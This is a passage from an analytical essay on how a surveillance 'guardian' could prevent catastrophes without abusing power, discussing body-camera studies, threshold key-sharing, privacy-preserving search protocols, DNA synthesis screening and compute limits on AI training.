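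Yokum and colleagues found no effect at night either, when other cameras record less. This is evidence against the explanation that bystanders' phones and street cameras were already restraining officers. Force and complaints also didn't change in either group after the body cameras arrived, which suggests that officers without them weren't behaving better because they often worked beside colleagues who had them. The figures on force are still a weakness because they came from officers' own reports.

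Other studies give mixed results. *Body cameras may have little effect on police and citizen behaviors* (2020) describes a review of 30 studies that found no clear or consistent effect on force. The review found fewer complaints, possibly because people reported less. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance, summarizing the same review, says cameras may reduce force where officers have less choice about when to switch them on. A later analysis found 9.6 percent less force on average, but the Council on Criminal Justice notes that this was mainly due to one study. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, 2025) pooled 18 studies of police reforms, ten of them on cameras. Force was 11 percent lower with reform, with a plausible range from 25 percent lower to 5 percent higher.

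So cameras alone probably don't change police behavior much. Brin could fairly reply that this is the wrong test, because the police usually control the footage, as in his first city. ProPublica identified 79 police killings in June 2022 that body cameras had recorded. More than a year later, the authorities or the victims' families had released footage of only 33. When reporters requested the rest, some departments offered it for a fee, in one case nearly $16,000.

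Releasing footage to the public might not deter everyone. Several of the Memphis officers who beat Tyre Nichols to death in 2023 knew their cameras were on. Prosecutors charged five officers with murder, but a state jury acquitted three of them in 2025.

### When exposure leads to punishment

Outsiders can also gather their own evidence. Open-source investigators reconstruct events from public material, such as online videos and satellite photos, and sometimes from leaked data. Bellingcat, a group that began with volunteers, traced the missile launcher that shot down Flight MH17 over Ukraine to a Russian army brigade. Official investigators later reached the same conclusion.

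| Case | How outsiders knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Rodney King, 1991 | A resident filmed Los Angeles police beating King | A state jury convicted nobody, but a federal jury later convicted two officers |
| Eric Garner, 2014 | A bystander filmed a New York officer holding Garner by the neck | A grand jury declined to indict, and the city fired the officer five years later |
| Flight MH17, 2014 | Investigators matched photos and videos of the launcher | A Dutch court convicted three absent men in 2022 |
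| George Floyd, 2020 | A bystander filmed a Minneapolis officer kneeling on Floyd's neck | A state jury convicted the officer of murder |
| Alexei Navalny, 2020 | Bellingcat and partners used leaked phone and travel records to identify Russian agents who had trailed Navalny before his poisoning | Russia prosecuted none of them and jailed Navalny, who died in prison |

The evidence was strong in all of these cases, and the results depended more on whether someone outside the exposed organization could bring charges and make arrests. In the King case, federal prosecutors were able to bring charges after the state trial ended without convictions. The Dutch court was independent and had good evidence, but it couldn't arrest anyone in Russia.

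The killing of Alex Pretti, whom federal officers shot in Minneapolis on January 24, 2026, shows how long the next step can take. Seven months later, his father said "The videos are pretty clear" in MPR News' *Alex Pretti's parents, sister call for accountability* (2026), but the family was still asking for justice. Blume (2026) reported in *ICE shootings* that Minnesota was investigating the officers. Keller and Thompson (2026) reported in *Alex Pretti's parents call on feds to share evidence* that on October 27 his parents were still pressing the federal government, which employed the officers, to share its evidence.

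A public video can still help citizens act together in a way that a secret report can't. In Weingast's account, officials behave when they expect citizens to resist together, and when everyone has seen a video of a violation, each group can tell that the others know about it too. But people may know about a violation and not care enough to act. McCluskey, in *Comments on David Brin's book The Transparent Society*, points out that politicians openly reward campaign donors with favors such as sugar import quotas, because no voter loses enough to vote differently. A guardian that mistreats a small, unpopular group could survive publicity for the same reason.

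### Can the public watch a guardian?

Brin asks on his website whether what the government knows about us matters more than what it might do to us. His distinction suggests that the public could watch the guardian's raids, detentions and closures while its methods stayed secret. Neighbors who film officers sealing a laboratory learn nothing about how to make a pathogen. The guardian could blur the laboratory's documents in its own footage and release it after a month, so that accomplices got no early warning.

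This would make it harder to make people disappear into secret cells, but it would do little about abuse that bystanders can't see. Nobody on the street could have filmed the FBI sending anonymous letters or the Stasi quietly destroying careers, and nobody can film an analyst searching a senator's messages.

Opening the control room to the public, as in Brin's second city, would cover more of this, but plotters could also watch and learn what the officers look for. A few citizens sworn to secrecy could watch instead, but they would then be insiders like the judges and inspectors. The public would have to trust them unless the system's good conduct could be proved to everyone, which is a hope behind what Nielsen calls "provably beneficial surveillance." Open-source investigation could also help plotters, because the kinds of phone and travel records that exposed Navalny's pursuers could expose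 a guardian's undercover officers to the people they are following.

### Could everyone be the guardian?

A public that could watch everything might catch plotters without a central agency. Tips from the public already help uncover many plots, and crowds are good at recognizing people. Brin reports that after soccer fans rioted in Newcastle in 1997, police published 80 faces from video footage and had a name for every one within days. Outsiders can sometimes find weapons programs too. In 2002 an exile group revealed Iran's secret enrichment site at Natanz, a Washington research group published satellite images of it, and international inspectors visited early the next year.

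But somebody still has to act on what the public sees. Aum's neighbors complained, and the Japanese police largely failed to respond. The cameras in Brin's second city also don't cover private homes, so six people growing a pathogen in a rented house would look ordinary from the street.

False alarms would also be a serious problem. If a million people in a city each reported one innocent stranger a year, the police would receive about 2,700 useless reports a day. If the police ignored them, some people would act on their suspicions themselves, and no one could stop a crowd the way a court can throw out a bad case. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, users of the discussion site Reddit compared photos and wrongly suspected a missing student, whose family then received many accusations.

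People who expect their neighbors to be watching may also stop doing harmless things that look odd. Brin wonders whether a transparent society would fill up with "finger-pointers" or would relax once everyone's faults were on view. No one has good evidence about a whole society of this kind. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney documented a fall in visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects after the Snowden leaks, which hints at conformity, although those readers presumably feared the government more than their neighbors. Mann and colleagues also warned that universal watching might "only serve the ends of the existing dominant power structure."

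Bostrom's argument for a guardian covers only acts that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose, whereas a crowd can punish whatever its loudest members dislike. Surveillance by the public can therefore provide useful warnings, but it is a poor substitute for an institution with rules.

### Fake video and cheap analysis

In 1998 Brin listed photographic fakery among the problems a transparent society would have to solve. By 2025 anyone could use commercial AI tools to make realistic video with matching speech. These tools make it easier to frame an official, or for a guardian to frame a suspect. In January 2026, after a masked immigration agent killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, people used AI to generate the face behind the mask. The face was made up, and some people gave it the name of a man who had nothing to do with the shooting.

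Fakes also let guilty officials dismiss real recordings. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno found that politicians could win back support by calling a true scandal fake if people had only read about it, but mostly not if people had seen video. They ran the experiments before convincing AI video was common, so video may be less effective against false denials now. Several recordings of the same event by unconnected people are harder to fake than one. A camera can also digitally sign its files to show that they haven't been altered since, but the signature doesn't show what happened before the recording began.

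AI can also review recordings that nobody has time to watch. In the Washington trial, each of the 1,189 officers with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year, averaging 11 minutes. That comes to about 145,000 hours a year, enough to occupy 80 full-time viewers. Jefferys and colleagues expect automated processing of this footage to give researchers a more complete record of how officers behave. It could reveal force that officers never reported, which the Washington trial could not count.

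Face recognition software lets a guardian search the footage from every street camera for one person. Citizens can run the same software only on the recordings they have, so automated analysis mostly helps whoever holds the most footage, which is the police if they keep theirs to themselves. An outside body with the right to copy all of the police footage could search it for misconduct just as quickly, without having to publish recordings of people being arrested or in distress.

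## Dividing control among several keyholders

An outside body with its own copy of police footage can find misconduct only after it happens. A stronger check would give outsiders part of the control, so that the guardian can't act, or can't read what it has collected, without their consent. If this works without slowing the guardian too much, a guardian can be effective without being centralized.

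### Any three of five

Suppose one official decides whether the guardian may act. In an invented example, the official fails to approve action in 5 percent of real emergencies and has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt, meaning willing to approve abuse. Now give the decision to five such officials and let the guardian act when any three agree. It fails to act only if at least three of the five fail at once. If they fail independently, the chance of that is:

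10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12 percent

The same calculation with 0.1 and 0.9 in place of 0.05 and 0.95 gives the chance that at least three are corrupt, which is about 0.86 percent. Other rules give very different results:

| Who must approve | Chance of failing to act in a real emergency | Chance that corrupt officials can approve abuse |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 5% | 10% |
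| Both of two | 9.8% | 1% |
| Any one of five | 0.00003% | 41% |
| Any two of five | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| Any three of five | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| Any four of five | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| All five | 23% | 0.001% |

Britain's double lock requires two officials to approve, which makes abuse less likely but failure to act more likely. Requiring any three of five officials is better on both counts than relying on one, because abuse would take three people and the group can still act if two are unavailable. Letting any one of the five act alone protects least against abuse. Bostrom describes a related problem, the unilateralist's curse, in which somebody will probably take an unwise step if enough people can each take it alone, even if they all mean well.

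These figures depend on the officials failing independently. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that something corrupts all five together, while each official's overall chance of being corrupt stays at 10 percent. The chance of abuse then rises from 0.86 percent to about 2.5 percent, and adding more officials can't bring it below 2 percent. Likewise, a 1 percent chance that one false report misleads all five raises the chance of failing to act from 0.12 percent to about 1.1 percent.

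The Soviet Union had three briefcases for authorizing the use of nuclear weapons. Bostrom notes that the leaders of the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev held all three at one point. Dividing control three ways gave little protection because one group of conspirators could take all the briefcases.

The easiest way to make keyholders fail together is to control their appointments. If a president fills one of the five seats with a loyalist, the chance of abuse rises to 5 percent. With two loyalists it is 27 percent, and with three, abuse is certain. Dividing the appointments among bodies such as the courts, the legislature and the opposition would help, as long as the president can't dismiss the people they choose.

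Waiting for a third answer also takes time. If each official has an 80 percent chance of answering before the deadline, at least three of the five will do so 94 percent of the time. At 50 percent, the panel does as well as one official. At 20 percent, it succeeds 6 percent of the time. A panel therefore works well when most members can answer in time, as in the earlier example of a laboratory raid with eight hours to decide, but not for a missile warning that leaves ten minutes.

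### Searching without seeing everything

The dilemma also requires a central body because someone has to piece together the scattered signs of a plot. Structured transparency is meant to allow this without letting anyone see all the information, though Bostrom hopes only for a system "somewhat resistant" to misuse.

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, define the idea more generally. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. A bomb-sniffing dog is a simple example, because it can show that a bag is safe without revealing what else is inside. They divide the problem into five parts, which might apply to a guardian as follows:

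| Part | Example for a guardian |
|---|---|
| Input privacy | Computers compare customer lists that the guardian can't read |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work out who is on the lists from the published totals |
| Input verification | A supplier's digital signature shows that nobody planted a false sale |
| Output verification | An auditor confirms that the guardian ran only the search a judge approved |
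| Flow governance | No single official can change what the system searches for |

The framework addresses three old difficulties. People who receive a copy of some data can do what they like with it. Useful facts usually come bundled with irrelevant ones, as when police watch a whole video to learn whether one person was there. And an overseer who sees everything needs an overseer too. Trask and colleagues think cryptography can greatly reduce the last two problems by letting auditors test data they can't read, but they think nobody can ever fully solve the copying problem.

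### One phone among 150,000

In the High Country Bandits case, the FBI obtained records of about 150,000 phones that had been near at least one of three banks when it was robbed. Only one phone had been near all three, and its owner turned out to be one of the robbers. But the FBI had also collected the numbers of about 150,000 other people.

Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum (2014), in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, designed a way to find that phone without revealing the others. It uses encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Several agencies take part, and each holds its own key:

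1. A custodian stores the phone numbers under a layer of encryption for every agency. This encryption includes a random ingredient, so the same number looks different each time it appears.
2. The agencies agree on which lists to compare, and each creates a temporary key for a second kind of encryption, which always scrambles the same number in the same way.
3. Each agency in turn removes its original layer from every entry and adds a layer of the second kind. The other agencies' layers keep the numbers hidden throughout.
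4. When all the agencies have finished, a phone that was near all three banks has the same scrambled form on all three lists, so they can spot the match without reading it.
5. If there are far more matches than expected, any agency can delete its temporary key, and nobody can read the results. Otherwise, the agencies jointly unscramble only the matches.

This works because the order of the layers doesn't matter. In the second kind of encryption, an agency raises a number to a secret power and keeps the remainder after dividing by a prime. If the phone number is 5 and the prime is 23, an agency whose secret power is 3 turns 5 into 10, and a second agency whose power is 7 turns 10 into 14. In the opposite order, 5 becomes 17 and then 14. Real systems use primes hundreds of digits long.

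The first version took 116.2 minutes to process 150,000 entries, with three computers standing in for the agencies. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) reports that a version that handled many entries at once took 10.5 minutes. It also describes a way to trace a suspect's contacts, and their contacts in turn, while the numbers stay encrypted. The search doesn't continue through very busy phones, so a popular pizza place doesn't link thousands of strangers. In a test on data from a Slovak social network, the search collected 27,338 encrypted contacts in about 110 seconds. The agencies can then compare such a list with others and decrypt only the overlap.

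A guardian could use the same method on the customer lists of several laboratory suppliers and see only the people who had bought a suspicious combination of products. These people might still be innocent, and police would have to investigate them in the usual way.

The protection works only if everyone follows the steps, no phone company secretly helps an agency, and at least one agency refuses to join the others in misuse. If all the agencies collude, they can read everything. The method also requires every agency's cooperation. With three agencies and the failure rates in the earlier example, the chance of abuse is only 0.1 percent, but the search fails in 14 percent of real emergencies.

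Courts could also make the limits meaningless by allowing so many matches that the agencies may unscramble everyone's data. In *Multiple Objectives of Lawful-Surveillance Protocols*, Feigenbaum and Ford call this a reasonable objection, but reply that it describes how surveillance works now and that public demands could change that. They may be right, but the method still needs a court willing to set strict limits.

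### Auditing orders that stay sealed

Cryptography can also let the public check secret court orders. American judges often seal orders that require companies to hand over people's emails and other data, and bar the companies from telling those people. Google received 27,850 requests from American law enforcement in 2016. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, complained that courts forget about many sealed orders, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent. Abuse can also go unnoticed. In 2016 police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest.

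Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed a public audit for such orders. It centers on a *ledger*, a public record that people can add to but not edit. Each participant posts *commitments*, which work like sealed envelopes: nobody can read the contents, and the person who sealed them can't change them later. Some also post *zero-knowledge arguments*, which prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The process runs as follows:

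1. A judge who approves an order posts a commitment to it, along with the date when the seal expires.
2. The agency sends its request to the company. It posts a commitment to the request and a zero-knowledge argument that the request matches a judge's order.
3. The company hands over the data. It posts a commitment to what it supplied and an argument that the order covered all of it.
4. Anyone can check the arguments. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the judge to reveal the order and confirm that it matches the original commitment.

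The Brooklyn prosecutor would have had trouble with this system, because no judge would have posted a commitment matching the forged orders.

The courts can also publish totals without revealing any judge's figures. They use *secret sharing*, which splits a number into pieces that reveal nothing unless someone has all of them. Suppose one judge issued seven orders and splits that number into 52, 80 and −125, while another issued four and splits that into 31, −90 and 63. Three higher courts each receive one piece from each judge and add them, getting 83, −10 and −62. These sums add up to the correct total, 11, but no court has learned either judge's number. The actual design uses twelve appeals courts. The courts can also answer harder questions, such as how many judges issued more than ten orders to Google, through *multiparty computation*, in which several parties calculate a result without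 showing each other their data.

In simulations, the appeals courts' part of the calculation took less than 20 seconds to total figures from 1,000 judges, slightly more than the whole federal judiciary. The harder questions took tens of minutes in large tests. Creating a zero-knowledge argument took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and checking one took at most about a third of a second. MIT CSAIL (2018) quoted Smith as hoping that court administrators would embrace the approach once "this proof of concept becomes reality".

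The biggest gap is that an agency and a company can agree to post nothing. Frankle and colleagues rely on trial judges to catch this by asking whether the evidence has matching entries on the ledger. This check is much less useful against an intelligence agency, whose evidence may never reach a trial. COINTELPRO would have left no entries, because the FBI didn't ask judges to approve it. The system also can't show that a judge was right to issue an order, only that the agency obeyed it.

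### Newer designs

A search for people who appear on every list misses a plotter who asks a friend to make one of the purchases. A search for names on, say, seven lists out of ten could still find the plotter, but it takes much more computation. In tests reported in *Practical Traceable Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (2025), an earlier method took more than nine hours to do this for ten lists of 32 entries each. The paper proposes two new methods that also show which participants hold each match, so investigators know whom to ask.

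*Privacy-Preserving Identifier Checking in 5G* (2025) proposes letting a phone company check whether a device is on a watch list without learning the device's identity. Police can identify some listed devices if a judge authorizes it.

The closest match to the three-of-five rule is a camera system in *Privacy-Preserving Smart Surveillance with Cross-Dataset Violence Detection and Decentralized Evidence Governance* (2026). When its software detects violence, it encrypts the video and splits the key among several people, a set number of whom must approve before anyone can watch. Under a three-of-five rule, the key is the height at which a secret parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each person holds one other point on the curve. Any three points determine the parabola, but two leave every possible key equally likely. If enough keyholders approve an improper request, the paper treats that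 as a governance decision, not a failure of the cryptography. This distinction is reasonable, but it leaves open how to choose keyholders who would refuse improper requests.

The assumption that participants follow the rules is also hard to remove. *Privacy-Preserving Runtime Verification* (2025), on monitoring a system without seeing its private data, notes that protection against participants who deliberately cheat may require much more computation. A compromise that needs less computation is to catch cheating only some of the time. That might deter an official who fears prison, but probably not one planning a coup.

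Emergencies need separate rules. *Seldom* (2024), a design for an anonymity network that can identify users in legitimate cases, requires that police be able to get data quickly when danger is imminent. It also requires that they can lose that access, in a way users can see, if they abuse it.

### Provably beneficial surveillance

Nielsen asks whether such tools could make surveillance good for liberty. He uses "provably beneficial surveillance" to mean a system that detects and suppresses catastrophic risks while guaranteeing freedoms at least as good as people have today. He doesn't think anyone could prove as a theorem that a system does this, because the claim is about the real world. He wants mathematical proofs where possible and very strong practical safeguards elsewhere.

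Nielsen's main reason for hope is that hardly anyone has tried. Most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, and they rarely divide the work among people with different motives. He is also surprised that Apple, which knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about most citizens, seems to have done so little harm. But Apple can't arrest people, and its customers can leave. Nielsen says surveillance is more naturally a monopoly than computation, which makes it harder to rely on competition to keep a guardian honest. He proposes a goal for research but doesn't offer a design.

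A more basic objection is that cryptography constrains only the system that uses it, and whoever commands the police or the army can replace that system. A government could order phone companies to hand over unencrypted customer records, or threaten three of the five keyholders. Feigenbaum and Ford accept that researchers can't stop agencies from developing their own tools. They also discuss the worry that a privacy-preserving search could give agencies a better excuse to block communications networks that don't create the records it searches.

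This objection shows that mathematics alone cannot control a guardian. But with divided keys, an official who could once have searched a senator's messages without help must now corrupt several people or openly replace the system. Open replacement gives citizens and other officials a clear violation to resist together, as in Weingast's account. Their success depends on how well organized they are, and that organization also keeps a state in the narrow corridor.

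Dividing control protects better if the system is slow to replace. If the cameras and stored recordings stay in place, new software might be enough to take over the system. Whoever seizes the headquarters gets much less if separate institutions hold the recordings and delete them after a few weeks.

### One world agency or many

The same choice arises internationally. A single world agency could give orders everywhere, but anyone who captured it would face no rival. National agencies that inspect each other are harder to capture all at once, but someone plotting a catastrophe needs only one of them to work badly.

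In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political theorist Daniel Deudney argues that people need protection from both anarchy and hierarchy, and that states can avoid both unrestrained rivalry and a world government by accepting arrangements that restrain them all. His main example is the United States before the Civil War, when the states gave up the right to make war and foreign policy separately but kept their own militias, and the federal army was small. He thinks nuclear weapons make similar mutual restraint necessary worldwide. The American example also shows the danger of such arrangements, since the union broke down in a war that killed more than 600,000 people.

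Brazil and Argentina provide a smaller and more successful example. Since 1991 they have run a joint agency in which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear sites, and each country has a good reason to look closely. But monitoring nuclear material at a limited number of sites is much easier than finding a few people with a pathogen.

Bostrom objects to relying on separate states because a single state that opts out may be enough for disaster. He compares such a state, even if it is otherwise well governed, to a failed state that shelters pirates. With one potential attacker per million people, as in the earlier example, guardians that stop 99.99 percent of attempts everywhere would let through about 0.8 on average. An unguarded country of 800,000 people would roughly double that number, and one of 80 million would raise it to about 81. Attackers from elsewhere could also move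 to the unguarded country.

The objection is much weaker if attackers are rare. If the world had only 80 attackers, the country of 800,000 people would add less than 0.01 expected attacks unless some attackers moved there. Its neighbors could also watch travelers and refuse to sell it the necessary equipment.

A world agency would still have weak links, because it would need local offices. If each of 193 national offices had a 1 percent chance of being useless, the chance that all of them worked would be only 14 percent, whether they belonged to one agency or to 193. One agency could replace a bad local director more easily, but separate agencies would be less likely to share a blind spot, so a second agency might notice a cross-border plot that the first had missed.

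Letting each national agency act abroad on its own would bring back the unilateralist's curse. A compromise is to let a large majority of states order an inspection of any member, without any member having a veto. The United Nations Security Council, by contrast, needs nine of its 15 votes to order action, and any of its five permanent members can veto it, so a permanent member that opted out could block any order against itself.

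## Whether narrower controls and better defences are enough

Dividing a guardian's keys makes abuse harder, but the guardian still has to watch many people to find a few plotters. Some critics think watching so many people is unnecessary. If every practical way to cause a catastrophe requires something scarce, governments can monitor that and leave most people alone. And if society can limit the damage from an attack, it doesn't have to stop every plot.

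### What makes a control point work

A control point works best when a product has few suppliers, inspectors can tell what it is, and attackers can't easily use something else. Few products meet all of these conditions:

| Product | Suppliers | Can inspectors recognize it? | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium | A few states | Yes, by measuring it | Plutonium, which is also scarce |
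| Synthetic DNA | Many companies, plus machines that fit on a laboratory bench | Usually, by reading the sequence | Altering DNA from natural sources |
| Advanced AI chips | A handful of factories that rely on one Dutch company's machines | Yes in large clusters, which use a lot of power | Better algorithms, which need fewer chips |
| Glass, metal and batteries in "easy nukes" | Everyone | Yes, but they are in every home | None needed |

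Uranium's scarcity is probably a large part of why no terrorist group has built a nuclear bomb. Synthetic DNA and AI chips are harder to control.

### Screening DNA orders

Biologists can send a DNA sequence to a company and receive the molecule by mail. Researchers made poliovirus from chemicals in 2002, and private companies then began working on ways to prevent misuse, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*. Screening usually works like this:

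1. The customer submits a sequence, and the supplier's software compares each stretch of it with the DNA of known organisms.
2. The software flags any stretch whose best match is a pathogen or toxin on a government control list. Under the rules that the Center for Health Security (2025) explains, it ignores a stretch that is identical to one in an unregulated organism.
3. If the software flags the order, staff check who the customer is and why they want the DNA.
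4. The supplier fills the order, refuses it or reports it.

Dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless ones, so without the exception for identical stretches, the software would flag many innocent orders. Screening orders is far less intrusive than the High-tech Panopticon because the supplier learns what customers buy, but not whom they talk to or what they do at home.

American rules changed twice in the fall of 2026. Since 2024, a federal framework had required scientists with federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that screen orders, but it largely let suppliers vouch for themselves. On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced it with a stricter policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main requirements. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic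 code, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that verified software hasn't authorized. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

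It doesn't cover privately funded buyers, but California's new law does, because it regulates suppliers and equipment makers whoever their customers are. Suppliers and makers that produce or sell in the state must follow the 2024 framework or pay up to $5,000 a day, about $1.8 million a year, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can sue them. The law fixes the September 2024 version of the framework as the standard, so California will keep enforcing rules that the federal government has dropped until the state legislature amends them. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* welcomes the law but warns that buyers can easily get around state rules.

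National legislation would fix much of this. Bills in both houses of Congress would cover suppliers regardless of who pays, but neither had passed by mid-November. Chief executives of leading AI companies and leaders of DNA manufacturers signed FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter asking for such a law. Large DNA companies have a commercial reason to want one, since firms that screen now compete with firms that avoid the expense. Their support makes a law more likely, but *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists industry capture of the regulator among the risks. Hopkins also suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep their American customers, which could spread screening without a treaty.

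### How well screening performs

Screening can fail because a supplier doesn't do it properly or because the software doesn't recognize a threat. In a 2023 exercise that the FBI knew about, a team including the biologist Kevin Esvelt placed disguised orders with dozens of suppliers, and nearly all shipped the material. The software has done better in recent tests. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four programs on fragments of dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned to look unfamiliar. Developers had recently updated all four to catch such redesigns. Two caught even short fragments reliably, and the other two improved after further upgrades. Even so, a program that catches known disguises may miss a new one.

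The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90 percent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Suppose exactly 80 percent screen, and nine in ten of those would catch a particular dangerous order. An attacker who picks a supplier at random has a 28 percent chance of getting the order through. If refusals have no consequences, the attacker can keep trying and will succeed after three or four attempts on average. If every refusal brings the police, most attackers never get a second try, so reporting is as important as refusing. An attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen will get through every time. Sentinel Bio wants to keep that information obscure, so even this narrow control needs some secrecy.

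*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, describes several experts' doubts about the federal policy. Esvelt supports it but worries that someone could split an order among several suppliers so that none sees anything suspicious. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that scientists can alter DNA without synthesizing it from scratch, and that the policy leaves older benchtop machines in use. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls verified screening real progress but isn't sure NIST will have the money to do its part.

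Suppliers could detect split orders by comparing their records, perhaps with the encrypted matching that Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum designed for phone records. That would make screening stronger but also bring it closer to a central guardian. Existing screening is worth having because it costs little and intrudes on few people. But a skilled person might get past it, and the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* calls it a "stopgap" until the government has a fuller biosecurity system.

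### Limiting large AI training runs

Some governments already use the amount of computation in an AI's training, or *compute*, as a rough measure of how dangerous the AI might be. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. Developers can estimate this number before training starts. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of expensive chips and a lot of electricity.

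The Machine Intelligence Research Institute believes that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. In 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the institute drafted a treaty based on computing thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and allow runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> only under monitoring. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a declared facility. An international agency would track chips from the factory onwards, inspect the facilities and check what the chips were doing, and could investigate suspected secret sites.

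A fixed threshold becomes less useful as algorithms improve. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will take about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> in two years, because 6 × 6 = 36. The table continues the trend and shows how long the run would take on 1,000 H100 chips, each doing about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second:

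| Years later | Operations needed | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 8 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 16 months |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 80 days |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 13 days |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 9 hours |

After about two and a half years, the computing power needed to reproduce the capability falls below the draft treaty's threshold. After five years, a single chip could reproduce it by running for about a year. The trend may not last that long, and some improvements help large runs much more than small ones, but regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold to keep the same capability under the ban.

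On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule covering only training runs above that threshold would have missed those models. Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test new ideas. This is a reason to control chips, since doing so limits experiments as well as final training runs.

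The draft treaty includes measures meant to stop the erosion. Its agency could change the thresholds, and member states would ban research that makes training much more efficient. To enforce the ban, inspectors could interview researchers and work inside companies as auditors. They would then be monitoring people who might have a forbidden idea as well as a scarce product, which is much closer to what Bostrom's imaginary government had to do about nuclear physics. Scher and colleagues think their agreement would have been technically sufficient if states had adopted it at once, but accept that later advances could weaken it and that the political will doesn't exist.

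They also put limits on the enforcers. Member states could sabotage or even bomb a project that was breaking the rules, but outside emergencies they would first have to try measures such as sanctions. They would have to limit harm to civilians where practicable, and couldn't use an attack to take territory or overthrow a government. They would publish their purpose, targets and conditions for stopping, and would stop once the agency confirmed that the danger was over.

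These are sensible rules, and the public statement would give other countries a standard for judging the attackers, as Hadfield and Weingast recommend. But the United States and China would lead the coalition, and no third country could force either of them to comply. The limits would depend mostly on the two watching each other. If they agreed to abuse the treaty, smaller states would have little protection.

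### Defenses that don't need to find the attacker

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made the general case for defense in a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*. He argues for speeding up technologies that make people safer without giving anyone more power over them, such as air filters, vaccines and secure software. He calls this approach d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for several words, including "defensive" and "decentralized". He argues that places where defense is easy tend to be freer, and cites Switzerland, whose mountains helped its people keep larger powers out.

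Disease is probably the best example. In *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks* (2020), Carl Shulman considers how a richer and more technically advanced society could make itself resistant to pandemics, partly with barriers, filtration and sterilization that work even on unidentified pathogens. These measures can have a large effect because reductions in transmission compound. If each infected person infects three others, one case leads to about 59,000 new infections in the tenth round. If cleaner air and masks halve transmission, it leads to about 58. If they cut transmission by 70 percent, each case leads to fewer than one new case on average, and the outbreak dies out. The same measures work whether the pathogen came from a terrorist, a careless laboratory or a bat, and they don't require surveillance. But to end an outbreak of a disease as contagious as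 measles, they would have to cut transmission by more than 90 percent.

Nielsen points out that a technology's danger also depends on what surrounds it. Fire is much less dangerous in a society with fire-resistant materials, fire engines and building codes. Better defences are therefore a good answer to the assumption that a guardian has to stop nearly every plot.

Someone still has to pay for the defenses. Nielsen notes that Buterin's ideas overlap with Bostrom's older principle of *differential technological development*, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He thinks neither has worked out how to make markets do this. A company that installs better air filters bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to people its workers would otherwise have infected. Nielsen suggests taxing dangerous technologies or creating new financial instruments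 to reward safety. He also worries that answering every technological problem with more technology transfers power to the people who design it. That power is more tolerable than that of a secret police force, but a company that runs a city's air sensors and software could still misuse it.

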